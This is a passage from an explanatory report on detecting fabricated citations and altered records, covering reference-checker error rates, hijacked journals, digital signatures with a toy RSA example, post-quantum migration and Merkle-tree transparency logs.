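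Here *b* is the share of references that are fabricated, *d* is the share of fabricated references that the checker flags, and *a* is the share of genuine references that it flags by mistake. In the example, *b* is 0.4% and *d* is 100%. Cleaning cuts *a* from about 4.5% to 1.1%. For half the flags to be right, *a* would have to fall to about 0.4%, or one genuine reference in 250.

Careful audits have had similar results. Denny and colleagues manually checked 464 flagged references in computing education papers and confirmed 30 as fabricated, about one in 15. In İlter's audit of survey papers, the share was one in 25.

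Existing tools fall much further short of the target. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references from three documents. The researchers had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, wrong DOIs and invented references.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Genuine references flagged, of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
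| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the genuine references. At that rate, it would raise about 500 false alarms on the journal's 1,000 references to find four fakes. The sample is too small for the exact rates to be reliable, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problems. Still, Badalova and Mayr are clearly right that a person should check the flags before anyone acts on them. They blame the false alarms on errors in reading PDF files and gaps in the databases, among other things. They also point out that detectors of AI-written text don't help here because they don't check whether a reference exists.

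When references come straight from a language model, a failed match usually means that something is wrong. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports an experiment in which models filled in missing citations and software matched the titles against the research database Dimensions. The researchers then examined 100 unmatched titles from each of two models. For GPT-5.1, 79 were either fabricated or real works under inaccurate titles, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 97 were. Authors who run a checker on their own AI drafts will therefore get far more out of it than a journal that runs it on everything it receives.

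### Gaps in the index

CourtListener is an incomplete index of decisions from many courts. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from the briefs they studied, all written before AI drafting, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of the missing ones had only a number from Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. Ambrogi found the same gap with CiteCheck AI, which gave his genuine Westlaw-only citations the same message as the ones he had made up.

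The harm a missing record does depends on what the checker does next. The test set in LePhantomCite included 129 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of them as false and GPT-5 only 24.0%, because GPT-5 more often searched elsewhere. In one excerpt, CourtListener returned a 404 for a 1996 decision with a Westlaw number. GPT-5 searched the web, found a court document in a university archive with the same number and case name, and accepted the citation. For many others it found no conclusive evidence and correctly left the question open. A tool that can only report "valid" or "invalid" will get some such cases wrong.

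### Fabricated works that an index lists

An index can also list works that don't exist, such as fabricated references that gain Google Scholar entries after several papers copy them. A human checker who sees an entry with a few citations will probably accept it. The checker can avoid this mistake by trying to open the text, because a fabricated work has no text to open.

That remedy fails when someone publishes a fake text. In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names* (2026) exposed little-known journals that were putting real researchers' names on AI-generated papers. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, received a Google Scholar alert for a paper on AI and sustainable development published under his name. He complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, which replied that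 the article was gone. But it was still online under another person's name, and two days later under a third, according to 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), a Chinese account of the investigation. A related journal had dozens of papers under the names of famous AI researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell.

A reference to Said's supposed paper would have passed most look-ups. The title was on Google Scholar, Said was real and worked in roughly that field, and the link led to a full text. He could tell at a glance that AI had written it, but a reader from another field might not. Maiberg (2026) reported in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that the names of non-existent researchers, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, have been spreading through academic publishing. Searching for an invented author is therefore no safer, because the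 search may well turn up several other papers under the same name.

### Cloned registries

Sometimes the whole collection is an imitation. The best-documented examples are *hijacked journals*, fake websites that fraudsters copy from legitimate journals to collect publication fees from researchers who think they are submitting to the real journals. *Unveiling the Predators* (2026) lists the copied features, including the name, logo and ISSN (an eight-digit number that identifies a journal).

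Orduña-Malea describes several ways to clone a journal. The easiest target is a journal with no website, because readers have nothing to compare the clone with. Fraudsters also buy a journal's old web address after it lapses, or register a similar one. In 2024 someone cloned the *International Journal of Latin American Religions* at an address that combined the name of its publisher, Springer, with New York City's domain ending. Fraudsters fill the cloned site with invented or plagiarised articles so that the journal looks active, and give them fake DOIs or DOIs that belong to other papers. Some clones rank above the real journal on Google. Some also carry honest research, sent in by authors who never learn that they paid a counterfeit journal.

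Anna Abalkina, a researcher who investigates these sites, keeps a list of them with Retraction Watch, a news site that covers research misconduct. The list started in 2022 with just over 100 entries, had 380 in October 2025 and has since passed 400. She adds 70 to 80 a year. The *Seybold Journal* has five clones. Abalkina estimates that some hijacked journals could earn more than $1 million within a few months if the Scopus index lists their papers. She cites a study that found plagiarism in 66% of a sample of papers from hijacked journals.

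Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, is one of the main indexes that universities use to judge research, and cloned journals have got into it repeatedly. Abalkina counted 67 cases since 2013, as Seadle reported in *Hijackers Target Scopus*. In 23 of them the journal's profile linked to the clone, in 33 the clone's articles were listed among the real journal's, and in the other 11 both happened. Elsevier responded by deleting all links to journal homepages, but this doesn't remove the clones' articles. Papers from hijacked journals also entered the World Health Organization's database of COVID-19 research.

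DOIs are the best defence against clones, as long as the reader follows the DOI to the website rather than starting from the website. Real DOIs start with 10, while some clones use ones that start with 16 or 20. If a clone borrows another paper's DOI, Crossref returns that paper's title. ISSNs are less reliable. The Retraction Watch (2022) list includes a clone of the *Academy of Management Annals* with the same two ISSNs as the original. Journals that have never used DOIs lack the protection DOIs give, which may be partly why small, local journals appeal to fraudsters.

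Lists of clones also cause errors when software matches them by name. Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, compared 8.7 million references from arXiv papers with lists of suspect journals. An Algerian government list matched 1,719 references to the *Journal of Scientific Computing*, a respected journal, but the entry appears to be for a clone with the same name and a different ISSN. Another 573 references named a journal that has been hijacked, and Florath can't tell from the name whether they cite the real journal or the copy.

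The lists also depend on a few people. The librarian Jeffrey Beall started the first one and stopped updating it in 2017. India's university regulator is dropping the journal list that included its record of clones, and LIBREAS, a library science journal, could not establish whether anyone will keep that record up to date. Abalkina keeps dead websites on her list because a later reader may need to explain a citation to one of them.

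Big publishers can often get a clone taken down. Abalkina says that Springer does this quickly, though a copy of Elsevier's *Journal of Informetrics* was still running after she reported it. Publicity has worked too. An agency calling itself Springer Journals Online, which sold authorship of papers, went offline four days after an exposé, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Springer’ agency website offering authorship for sale goes down* (2026). But a new site costs little, and the people behind many clones are anonymous.

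Even the correct web address is not always safe. In September 2026, visitors to three of Elsevier's real domains landed on a page showing the name of the hacking group LAPSUS$ and a countdown to its next victim, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Brief hijack makes Elsevier domains redirect to LAPSUS$ "Chapter II" page*. That page was obviously not a journal, but someone who controls a publisher's real domain could also use it to serve a paper with a few altered figures, and a reader who checked the address bar would see nothing wrong.

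## Digital signatures and timestamps

Checking the address bar does not help when an attacker controls the real website, as happened briefly with three of Elsevier's sites in September 2026. A *digital signature* avoids this problem because it travels with the file. The issuer computes it from the document with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, wherever they got the file. A valid signature is strong evidence that the file came from the issuer and has not been altered, but not that its content is true or that the registry is complete.

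### Signing a ruling with small numbers

Signing starts with a *hash*, which is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any part of the file does. SHA-256, the most widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

RSA is the oldest signature method still in wide use. Suppose a court rules that a council "may" house someone, and the hash of the ruling is 65. The court has picked two secret prime numbers, 61 and 53, and multiplied them to get n = 3233. It publishes n and a public exponent, 17, and keeps a secret exponent, 2753. To sign, it raises the hash to the secret exponent and takes the remainder after dividing by n (written "mod n"):

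signature = 65^2753 mod 3233 = 588

A reader who has the ruling and the signature reverses this with the public exponent:

588^17 mod 3233 = 65

This takes only a few steps by hand. Squaring 588 and taking the remainder gives 3046. Doing the same three more times gives 2639, 439 and then 1974, which is the remainder of the 16th power. Multiplying by 588 and taking the remainder gives 65. The reader hashes the ruling, also gets 65, and so accepts it.

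If someone changes "may" to "must" and the hash becomes 66, the check fails because the old signature still gives 65. To pass the check, the forger needs a number whose 17th power leaves a remainder of 66 when divided by 3233, and the practical way to find one is with the secret exponent, 2753. Anyone who knows the two primes, 61 and 53, can work out this exponent, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is one more than a multiple of (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120. RSA therefore depends on nobody being able to split n into its primes. Splitting 3233 is easy, but most real keys now use an n of 2,048 bits, or 617 digits.

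A forger can also choose a signature first and then look for a ruling that matches it. The 17th power of 2 leaves a remainder of 1752 when divided by the modulus, so 2 is a valid signature for any ruling whose hash is 1752. Writing a ruling with that hash would take a few thousand attempts here but is infeasible with SHA-256.

### Whose key, and when

Checking a digital signature shows that whoever holds the secret key signed the file, but not who that is. A forger can easily make a new pair of keys and publish the public one under a court's name. To guard against this, a company or agency called a certificate authority signs a statement, called a *certificate*, that a public key belongs to a named organisation. The authority usually has its own certificate from another authority, and so on up to one that the reader's software already trusts. The software has to check every certificate in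 this chain.

If a thief steals a secret key, the authority *revokes* the certificate by adding it to a public list or by reporting it as revoked to software that checks. Documents that the real owner signed before the theft should remain valid. But the thief can set a computer's clock back and sign a forgery with last year's date, and nothing in the signature distinguishes the forgery from a genuine document.

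A *trusted timestamp* can distinguish signatures made before a key was stolen from those made after. The signer sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The authority never sees the document. If a court's key is stolen in March, its signatures with timestamps from February or earlier can still be trusted, because the thief can't obtain a February timestamp. EU law presumes that timestamps from approved providers show the correct time. A timestamp proves only that the hash existed by that time, so a forgery made today can have a valid timestamp from today.

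### Signed documents in Washington and Brussels

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) publishes the laws, regulations and other official documents of the federal government. It started digitally signing PDFs in 2008 and now states that every PDF on GovInfo, its free website, is signed. The site also holds opinions from many federal courts, so those are signed by GPO rather than by the judges.

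PDFs signed by the U.S. Government Publishing Office (GPO) display a blue ribbon and the name of the signer, the Superintendent of Documents, when opened in Adobe Acrobat or Reader. The ribbon indicates that nobody has changed the document since GPO released it. If someone has altered the file, a yellow warning icon replaces the ribbon, and the reader can open the version that GPO originally signed. GPO recommends Adobe's software because a web browser may show the PDF without checking the signature.

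GPO also publishes SHA-256 hashes of its files in each document's metadata. A reader can hash a downloaded file and compare the two values, which works for formats that carry no signature. But the hash comes from the same website as the file, so an intruder who could replace one could probably replace both. Public logs can expose such a swap.

EU laws take effect through publication in the *Official Journal*. Only the printed edition was authentic until 1 July 2013, when Regulation 216/2013 gave the electronic edition that status and required it to carry an electronic signature backed by a certificate from an approved provider. An amendment in 2018 allowed an electronic seal, which works in the same way but belongs to an institution instead of a person. Since October 2023 the EU has published each act as a separate file. Readers can download the PDF for free from EUR-Lex and check its signature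 or seal with software that recognises the approved providers. Many people instead read the site's consolidated texts, which merge a law with its later amendments but have no legal force.

Some courts and standards bodies sign their own documents. The Reporter of Decisions for Illinois's higher courts digitally signs the official reports of their opinions. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has had a procedure for signing its drafts since 2009. It puts the signature in a separate file so that programs that don't support signatures can still open the draft. Agencies that don't want to run a signing system can have the U.S. Government Publishing Office sign their PDFs and return them with the agency's own seal.

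### The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act

Many American states publish their laws online. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011) is a model law for state legislatures to adopt. A state that adopts it and publishes a legal text only in electronic form must designate the electronic version as official, authenticate it, preserve it and keep it permanently available to the public. A state that also prints the text can avoid all these duties by leaving print as the official version.

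To authenticate a text, the publisher must give users a way to determine that their copy is "unaltered from the official record published by the publisher". The Act doesn't mention digital signatures, so a state could use published hashes instead.

In return, the law presumes that an authenticated text is accurate. Anyone who disputes this has to prove that the text is more likely than not inauthentic. The presumption extends to authenticated texts from other states that have adopted a similar law, so a lawyer in Nevada can rely on Oregon's official website for Oregon's statutes. If the same rule had applied to the tax authority's cases in Harber, the taxpayer, who asked how the tribunal could be confident that they were genuine, would have had to produce evidence against them. The presumption doesn't cover copies from commercial databases, because the Act applies only to what the official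 publisher releases.

The American Association of Law Libraries' *UELMA Enactments* lists 22 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands as having enacted UELMA, most recently Indiana in March 2022. Every version covers statutes or session laws, and most cover regulations. Only seven of the 22 states (Connecticut, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland and Pennsylvania) clearly include court decisions, the records that fabricated legal citations usually imitate. The standard text also covers only material first published electronically after the law took effect, which leaves out most older decisions.

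Twelve states expected no cost at all, Oregon and Texas expected no significant cost, and Michigan could not put a figure on it. The other seven estimated modest sums before enactment:

| State | Set-up | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | $135,000 to $165,000 | $40,000 to $70,000 a year |
| Colorado | $198,912, with no breakdown | Not given separately |
| Utah | $178,000 | $45,000 |
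| North Dakota | $85,000 | $30,000 every two years |
| Maryland | $28,500 in the first year | $20,500 a year |
| Indiana | $30,000 to $50,000 if it hired a programmer | None expected |
| Ohio | Not given separately | Probably over $100,000 a year for a new publishing contract |

These are forecasts, and they don't all measure the same thing. California's includes archiving and storage, while Ohio's is the price of a whole contract with a company such as LexisNexis. Still, they suggest money is not the main reason 28 states have not adopted the law.

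### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature covers a particular file, but most people who rely on a record never receive that file. They read a quotation in a brief, a copy on another website or an answer from a language model. GPO warns that text copied from a signed PDF does not carry the signature. It also recommends that readers who want to annotate a signed document print it to a new PDF, which still shows the Seal of Authenticity but has no signature. The image of the seal is therefore not evidence that a document is authentic, although it is the part that readers notice.

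The attestation can also survive as ordinary text. For example, the White House order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) appears as a signed PDF in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Software that extracts the PDF's text also extracts GPO's statement that nobody has altered the document. Anyone could type the same words under a forgery. The signed file does establish the order's correct number, which is 14412 in the Federal Register but 14409 in the White House's own web copy. The Office of the Federal Register assigns these numbers, so a lawyer who copied the one on the web page would cite the order wrongly.

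Most genuine records are unsigned, so a missing signature usually proves little. Suppose a court signs a share *s* of its judgments and forgers sign none. Then:

odds of forgery given no signature = earlier odds × 1 / (1 − s)

A missing signature multiplies the odds of forgery by only 1.05 if a court signs 5% of its judgments, but by 100 if it signs 99%. Most of the benefit therefore comes when an issuer signs nearly everything and readers know it. The U.S. Government Publishing Office (GPO) comes close to this for PDFs downloaded directly from GovInfo, but a reader can't tell whether an unsigned copy is a forgery or a genuine document that lost its signature when somebody printed it to a new file.

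Few readers will probably check signatures. Checking requires software that supports it and a reader who knows what the ribbon icon on a signed document means, and a browser that skips the check gives no warning. A lawyer who doesn't take a minute to search for a case by name is unlikely to inspect its certificate chain. Software that checks automatically is more promising, because a computer can verify a signature in a fraction of a second.

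The signer may also sign something false. *C2PA* is an industry standard for signed statements, attached to images, that record how the images were made or edited. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with an AI model and embedded an invisible watermark in each identifying it as AI-made. They signed the images with two versions of the statement. One recorded that an AI model had created the image. The other recorded only that a photo editor had edited it and left out the field for its origin. Both versions used the same key and timestamp service, and both passed the signature check because the standard does not require signers to disclose that an image is AI-made.

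The team used certificates they had issued themselves, so software that requires a recognised authority would have rejected or flagged them. This matters little for the main point, because a recognised certificate would have confirmed the signer's identity without correcting the omission.

The proposed remedy, checking the watermark against the signed statement, sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that had first been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. Judgments and papers rarely carry a watermark, so the independent evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the registry or the supposed author. If the journal that put Alan Said's name on an AI-generated paper had signed the PDF, the signature would have been valid, but it would have proved only that the paper came from that journal, not that Said wrote it.

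### Signatures that outlive their algorithms

Courts and libraries keep records for centuries, but certificates for signing documents typically last only a few years. Expiry can make a genuine signature hard to check, because certificate authorities may stop reporting whether an expired certificate was ever revoked. A careful signer stores evidence that the certificate hasn't been revoked, with a trusted timestamp, in the file when signing it. Without this evidence, software may show a warning on an unaltered document, and readers who see enough of these warnings will learn to ignore them.

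Algorithms can also become insecure as methods of attacking them improve. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDFs with the same hash under SHA-1, an older algorithm. A signature on that hash would be valid for both files.

The news in 2026 concerned RSA keys of 1,024 bits, which were once standard. The small court example illustrates the weakness. Suppose the court's signing machine signs any number it receives, and a forger sends it 5 and 13. The signatures are 385 and 413. Their product is 159,005, which leaves a remainder of 588 when divided by 3233. That remainder is a valid signature on 65, because 5 × 13 = 65. The forger now has a signed ruling that the court never saw, without knowing the secret exponent. Real systems prevent this by filling the rest of the number with a fixed pattern, called *padding*, so that products almost never have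 the right form.

Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, improved a far more elaborate attack based on the same property. According to Antipov's Russian account of the research, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026), the agents forged one signature with the equivalent of 391 years of work by a single processor core. Another group's experiment in September took 1,380. Most of the gain came from better code. The calculation took 3.2 days on as many as 300,000 cores, compared with five months in the earlier experiment. Splitting the same key into its primes would take an estimated 500,000 to one million core-years.

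The attack needs about four billion signatures on numbers that the attacker chooses, so the attacker must have access to the signing system. Padding offers no extra protection in one common set-up if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes that the system signs. The attack doesn't work against a device that computes the document's hash itself. DeepMind's agents attacked a software imitation of a signing device, while the earlier group attacked real hardware.

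A publisher that no longer uses an old key is safe from this attack, because there is nothing left to query. Factoring still threatens retired keys, since it needs only the public key. The DeepMind work proposed a shared preparation that would take about as much computation as breaking one key, after which each further 1,024-bit key would take about a thirtieth as much. By that estimate, breaking a hundred old keys would take little more computation than breaking four separately. Nobody has yet run the method on real keys, but the factoring record is getting closer to 1,024 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September.

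The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal cryptography standards, has long barred new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows people to verify old ones. That is reasonable while factoring such a key takes so much computation. Once someone factors a key, however, they can sign a new document with an old date, and the forgery will pass the same check as genuine documents from that time unless the reader also requires a timestamp.

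*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that the 2,048-bit keys in general use remain secure against these methods. But in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies' unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms. They said that the new post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. The US government responded by urging a faster move to those standards, so the weaknesses are most likely in current public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves.

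### Replacements

A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA keys, though none exists yet. *Post-quantum* algorithms are designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The US Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies carry out the June order, compares the replacements in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). NIST has approved two general-purpose signature methods. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and its signatures are a few thousand bytes long. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, but its signatures are slower to make and can be tens of thousands of bytes long.

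SLH-DSA looks like the better choice for records, since every signature already depends on a hash function and SLH-DSA adds no second mathematical assumption that might fail. Its signatures are large, which is a nuisance for a website that sends one with every connection but hardly matters for a judgment that a court signs once and people read for decades.

In late November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that, for very large sizes, solves some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA much faster than any previously known method. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the results in advance, concludes that they don't threaten the standard at its real size. It estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is beyond any conceivable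 computer. It expects the attack to improve, though, and recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another.

Some systems have started using ML-DSA to sign software and certificates. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, advises people who already use it to continue, because a hasty change is riskier than the attack. Newer candidates may fare worse. Claude Mythos Preview, working with only occasional human guidance, found an attack on HAWK, a signature method that had been a candidate for standardisation. Doubling HAWK's key size would restore its security but remove many of its advantages, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*.

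A cautious issuer can sign each document with both an old method and a new one and tell readers to accept it only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both methods. OMB calls this a complicated stopgap. That is fair for large networks, but an office that signs a few hundred documents a day can manage it more easily.

The June order requires agencies to use post-quantum signatures on their most important systems by the end of 2031, and OMB expects them to finish the remaining systems by 2035. GPO is part of the legislative branch, so the order does not appear to bind it. The National Security Agency urged a faster transition on 2 December, although its joint statement with two other agencies described no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

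### Renewing old signatures

New algorithms protect new records. An archive can protect the records it already holds by adding fresh timestamps before the old algorithms fail.

Suppose a court signs and timestamps a judgment with RSA in 2026. In 2030 the archive hashes the judgment, the signature and the first timestamp together, and gets a new timestamp signed with SLH-DSA. In 2045 someone breaks RSA and forges a judgment with a 2026 date. The forger can forge the court's signature and the first timestamp, because both used RSA, but can't produce a second timestamp from 2030. A reader who requires the second timestamp will reject the forgery and accept the original. When SLH-DSA starts to look weak, the archive adds a third timestamp.

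If the hash function itself is weakening, the archive has to hash the original files again with a stronger one, because a new timestamp on an old hash would still depend on the old function. Renewal takes little work in either case, because the archive can put the hashes of a million files in one list and timestamp the list.

An archive must add new timestamps to its records before the algorithm behind the old ones fails, which is difficult when labs can find weaknesses that they don't publish. It must also be sure by then that its collection contains no forgeries, because any forgery will get the same new timestamp as the authentic records.

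Timestamps are also useful for the many genuine records that nobody signed. If an archive timestamps its scans of old paper records and its unsigned PDFs now, it can prove that they existed in 2026, though not who wrote them. Anyone who later doubts one of them can at least rule out a forgery by any model built after 2026.

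## Public logs that expose silent changes

A digital signature protects a record against outsiders, but not against the registry, which holds the signing key. A court that quietly rewrites a ruling can sign the new version and post it at the old address, and a reader who checks the signature will find nothing wrong. Timestamping the original helps only if somebody kept a copy of it. A *transparency log* is meant to address this threat. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot alter or remove them without detection.

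### Records that changed after publication

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). It also cited declarations from four people who the appeals court said "may not even exist", and quoted phrases that do not appear in the law. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and the judge's staff had posted that draft by mistake.

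The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The next day the court removed the order from the public docket, the official list of documents in a case, and replaced it with a corrected version. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reported that the new version had a filing stamp of 20 July, although Wingate had signed it on 22 July. On 1 August he refused to put the original back.

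Wingate (2025) wrote to the judiciary's administrators that a docket entry recorded the replacement and that no policy required judges to mark a corrected opinion as altered. He had removed the original because he didn't want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite it. But the docket entry didn't include the old text, so readers couldn't tell from it what had changed. The original stayed public only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

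In October 2026 the appeals court called itself "lucky" that they had. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the court cancelled a later injunction by Wingate and gave the case to another judge. The court also found that the corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation 15 months earlier.

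Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion on the same day that Wingate's court replaced the order. The opinion, in a securities case against a drug company, contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of real cases. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research without permission, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Neals, too, left a notice on the docket. Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges to restore their original orders to preserve a transparent history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate declined to restore his.

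Official data can change in the same way. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, describe a dataset on veterans' use of health care that had not changed since its publication in 2022. On 5 March 2025 somebody renamed its "gender" column "sex". Its change log was still empty on 1 May. *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data, quotes their totals. Of 232 health datasets, 114 had changed substantially, 106 of them by replacing "gender" with "sex", and only 15 of the 114 had any note of a change.

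The agencies were probably following a presidential order on the use of the words "gender" and "sex". The new label made the description more consistent in a quarter of the altered datasets, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*. But some people answer a survey question about gender differently from one about sex, so the label affects what the numbers mean. Freilich and Kesselheim found the alterations by comparing the datasets with copies in the Internet Archive, which had no copy of many datasets. They compared only the wording, and Euronews (2025) noted that it was unclear whether any numbers had changed too.

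In both the Mississippi and health data cases, people could prove that the records had changed only because someone outside the registry happened to have kept the old version.

### One hash for a whole collection

A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, condenses a collection of any size into one hash. The operator hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, the *root*, is left.

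Suppose a court has issued eight judgments and that hashes are only two digits long. To join a left hash L and a right hash R, the court uses a toy rule in place of SHA-256:

joined hash = (3L + 7R) mod 100

So 12 and 47 give 36 + 329 = 365, which leaves 65. The whole tree looks like this:

| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
| --- | --- |
| Eight judgments | 12, 47, 40, 31, 66, 90, 24, 53 |
| Four pairs | 65, 37, 28, 43 |
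| Two halves | 54, 85 |
| Root | 57 |

The court signs the root, 57, and publishes it. A reader who has the sixth judgment can now check that it belongs to the collection without downloading the other seven. The court sends an *inclusion proof*, which consists of three hashes: 66, 43 and 54. The reader hashes the judgment, gets 90, and works upwards:

- 66 and 90 give 28.
- 28 and 43 give 85.
- 54 and 85 give 57, which matches the published root.

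If someone has changed a word in the judgment and its hash is now 92, the same steps give 42, then 27, then 51, and the check fails. Anyone could cheat the toy rule by solving a small equation to find other hashes that lead to 57, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256. Real logs also add one byte in front of a record and a different byte in front of a pair before hashing. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, includes this rule so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

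The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds only one level, so eight records need three hashes. CourtListener's database covers about 18 million citations, which is between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵. A tree with one entry for each would need at most 25 hashes per proof, or 800 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of the actions that AI agents take on a personal computer. Its proofs at 10,000 entries were 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, which matches the formula.

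### Checking that the past has not changed

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree with today's root. A registry could still change a record, rebuild the tree and publish a new root, so readers also need a *consistency proof*, which shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged.

Suppose the court had published a root when it had only six judgments. The first four form the half whose hash is 54, and the next two form the pair whose hash is 28. Joining them gives 58, so the old root was 58. Two more judgments have since brought the root to 57. To connect the two roots, the court sends 54, 28 and 43, and the reader does two calculations:

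- 54 and 28 give 58, the old root.
- 28 and 43 give 85, then 54 and 85 give 57, the new root.

Both calculations use the same 54 and 28, and those two hashes fix the contents of the first six judgments. The new log therefore begins with all the records of the old one, in the same order. If the court had altered the second judgment so that its hash became 48, the first half would hash to 75 instead of 54, and no correct calculation would produce 58. A consistency proof for 18 million records has at most 26 hashes, by Laurie and colleagues' formula.

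If the Mississippi court had kept such a log, it would have entered the order of 20 July that day and could have added the corrected order on 23 July as a new entry. It could not have replaced the old entry, whatever date it stamped on the new order, without the next consistency proof failing for anyone who had saved an earlier root.

The log would not have saved the text, since a document can't be recovered from its hash, so someone still had to keep a copy. But the log would have made that copy stronger evidence. The state's exhibit was persuasive because the court didn't dispute it, whereas a copy that matches a logged hash is persuasive even if it is disputed.

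### Proving that a record does not exist

A log in order of publication doesn't help a reader detect a fabricated reference, because the reader would have to check every entry to be sure that the cited case is missing. A second tree that holds the same records sorted by identifier solves this problem.

Suppose a registry holds eight High Court judgments from one year, sorted by number, with the numbers 2431, 2433, 2434, 2435, 2438, 2440, 2441 and 2445. If a brief cites number 2437, the registry returns the entries for 2435 and 2438 with an inclusion proof for each. The pattern of left and right turns in each proof fixes the entry's position, showing that 2435 is fourth and 2438 is fifth. Since they are neighbours in a sorted list, the registry holds no 2437. For a number below 2431 or above 2445, the entry at that end is enough. Such a *proof of absence* takes at most 1,600 bytes for 18 million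 records.

The proof assumes that the list is in order. A registry could hide 2437 by putting it in ninth place, after 2445, and still show two neighbouring entries that seem to prove it is missing. Somebody therefore has to download the whole list now and then and check the order. Adding a record in the middle also changes the shape of the sorted tree, so the tree has no short consistency proof. To deal with this, an operator can keep both trees and record each new root of the sorted one in the chronological log.

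As with an ordinary search, an absent number proves little if the registry is incomplete. The court may have given a judgment numbered 2437 and never sent it to the registry. Suppose that 0.4% of citations are invented and the registry holds none of them. If it also lacks 10% of the genuine ones, as CourtListener roughly does, 25 of every 26 absent citations are real. If it lacks only 0.1%, four out of five are invented. Cryptography cannot supply the missing judgments, so courts have to send in every one.

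Matching a citation to the right entry is also a problem. The invented *El Gendi* case had the number of a real judgment about business rates, so a tree sorted by number would have returned a valid inclusion proof for that judgment. A tree sorted by name would need the exact spelling, so it would correctly report no entry under "U.S. Dep't of Justice" for a case that the registry lists under the department's full name.

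A proof of absence is better evidence than a "not found" page, which shows only what one website returned to one person at one moment. The proof is a small file that a lawyer can attach to a letter, and anyone with the signed root can check it later without access to the website. It also stops a registry from falsely denying that it holds a record, as long as someone has checked the sorted tree against the log.

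### Two histories for two readers

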